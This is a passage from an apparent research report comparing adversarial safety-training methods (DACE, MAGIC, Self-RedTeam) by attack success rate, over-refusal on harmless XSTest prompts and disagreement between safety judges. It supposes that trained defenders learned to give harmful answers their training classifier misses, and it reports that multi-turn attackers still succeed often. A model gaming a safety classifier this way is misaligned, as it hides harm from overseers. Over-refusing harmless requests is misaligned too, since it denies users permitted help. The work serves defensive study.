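| Plain HarmBench requests, GPT-4o | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% | 12.2% |

DACE was safer than MAGIC with no extra over-refusal on this model, and its general ability scores stayed close to the untrained model's. But on Llama-3.1-8B, DACE answered fewer harmless XSTest prompts than MAGIC, 89.4% against 93.2%. Because DACE adds both the variety bonus and the pool, the comparison with MAGIC can't show how much each contributed.

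The last two rows suggest that the scores overstate the gains. Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o agree closely about the untrained model, but GPT-4o counts about 13 times as many harmful answers from the DACE defender as Qwen3Guard does. MAGIC and DACE both trained on Qwen3Guard's labels, so their defenders may have learned to give harmful answers that it misses. Self-RedTeam trained with WildGuard and has a similar gap between the two counts, which suggests that safety classifiers miss some of the same harmful answers. The two tests may also use different samples of HarmBench requests, which could explain part of the difference.

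DACE still does better than MAGIC with GPT-4o as the independent judge. Across six tests, five of them using automated attackers, its attack success rate averaged 4.3 percentage points lower on Qwen2.5-7B and 11.3 points lower on Llama-3.1-8B. Attacks spread over several turns remain a largely unsolved problem. When an attacker could try ten approaches to each request, it succeeded on 79.1% of requests against the DACE defender, compared with 94.9% against the untrained model.
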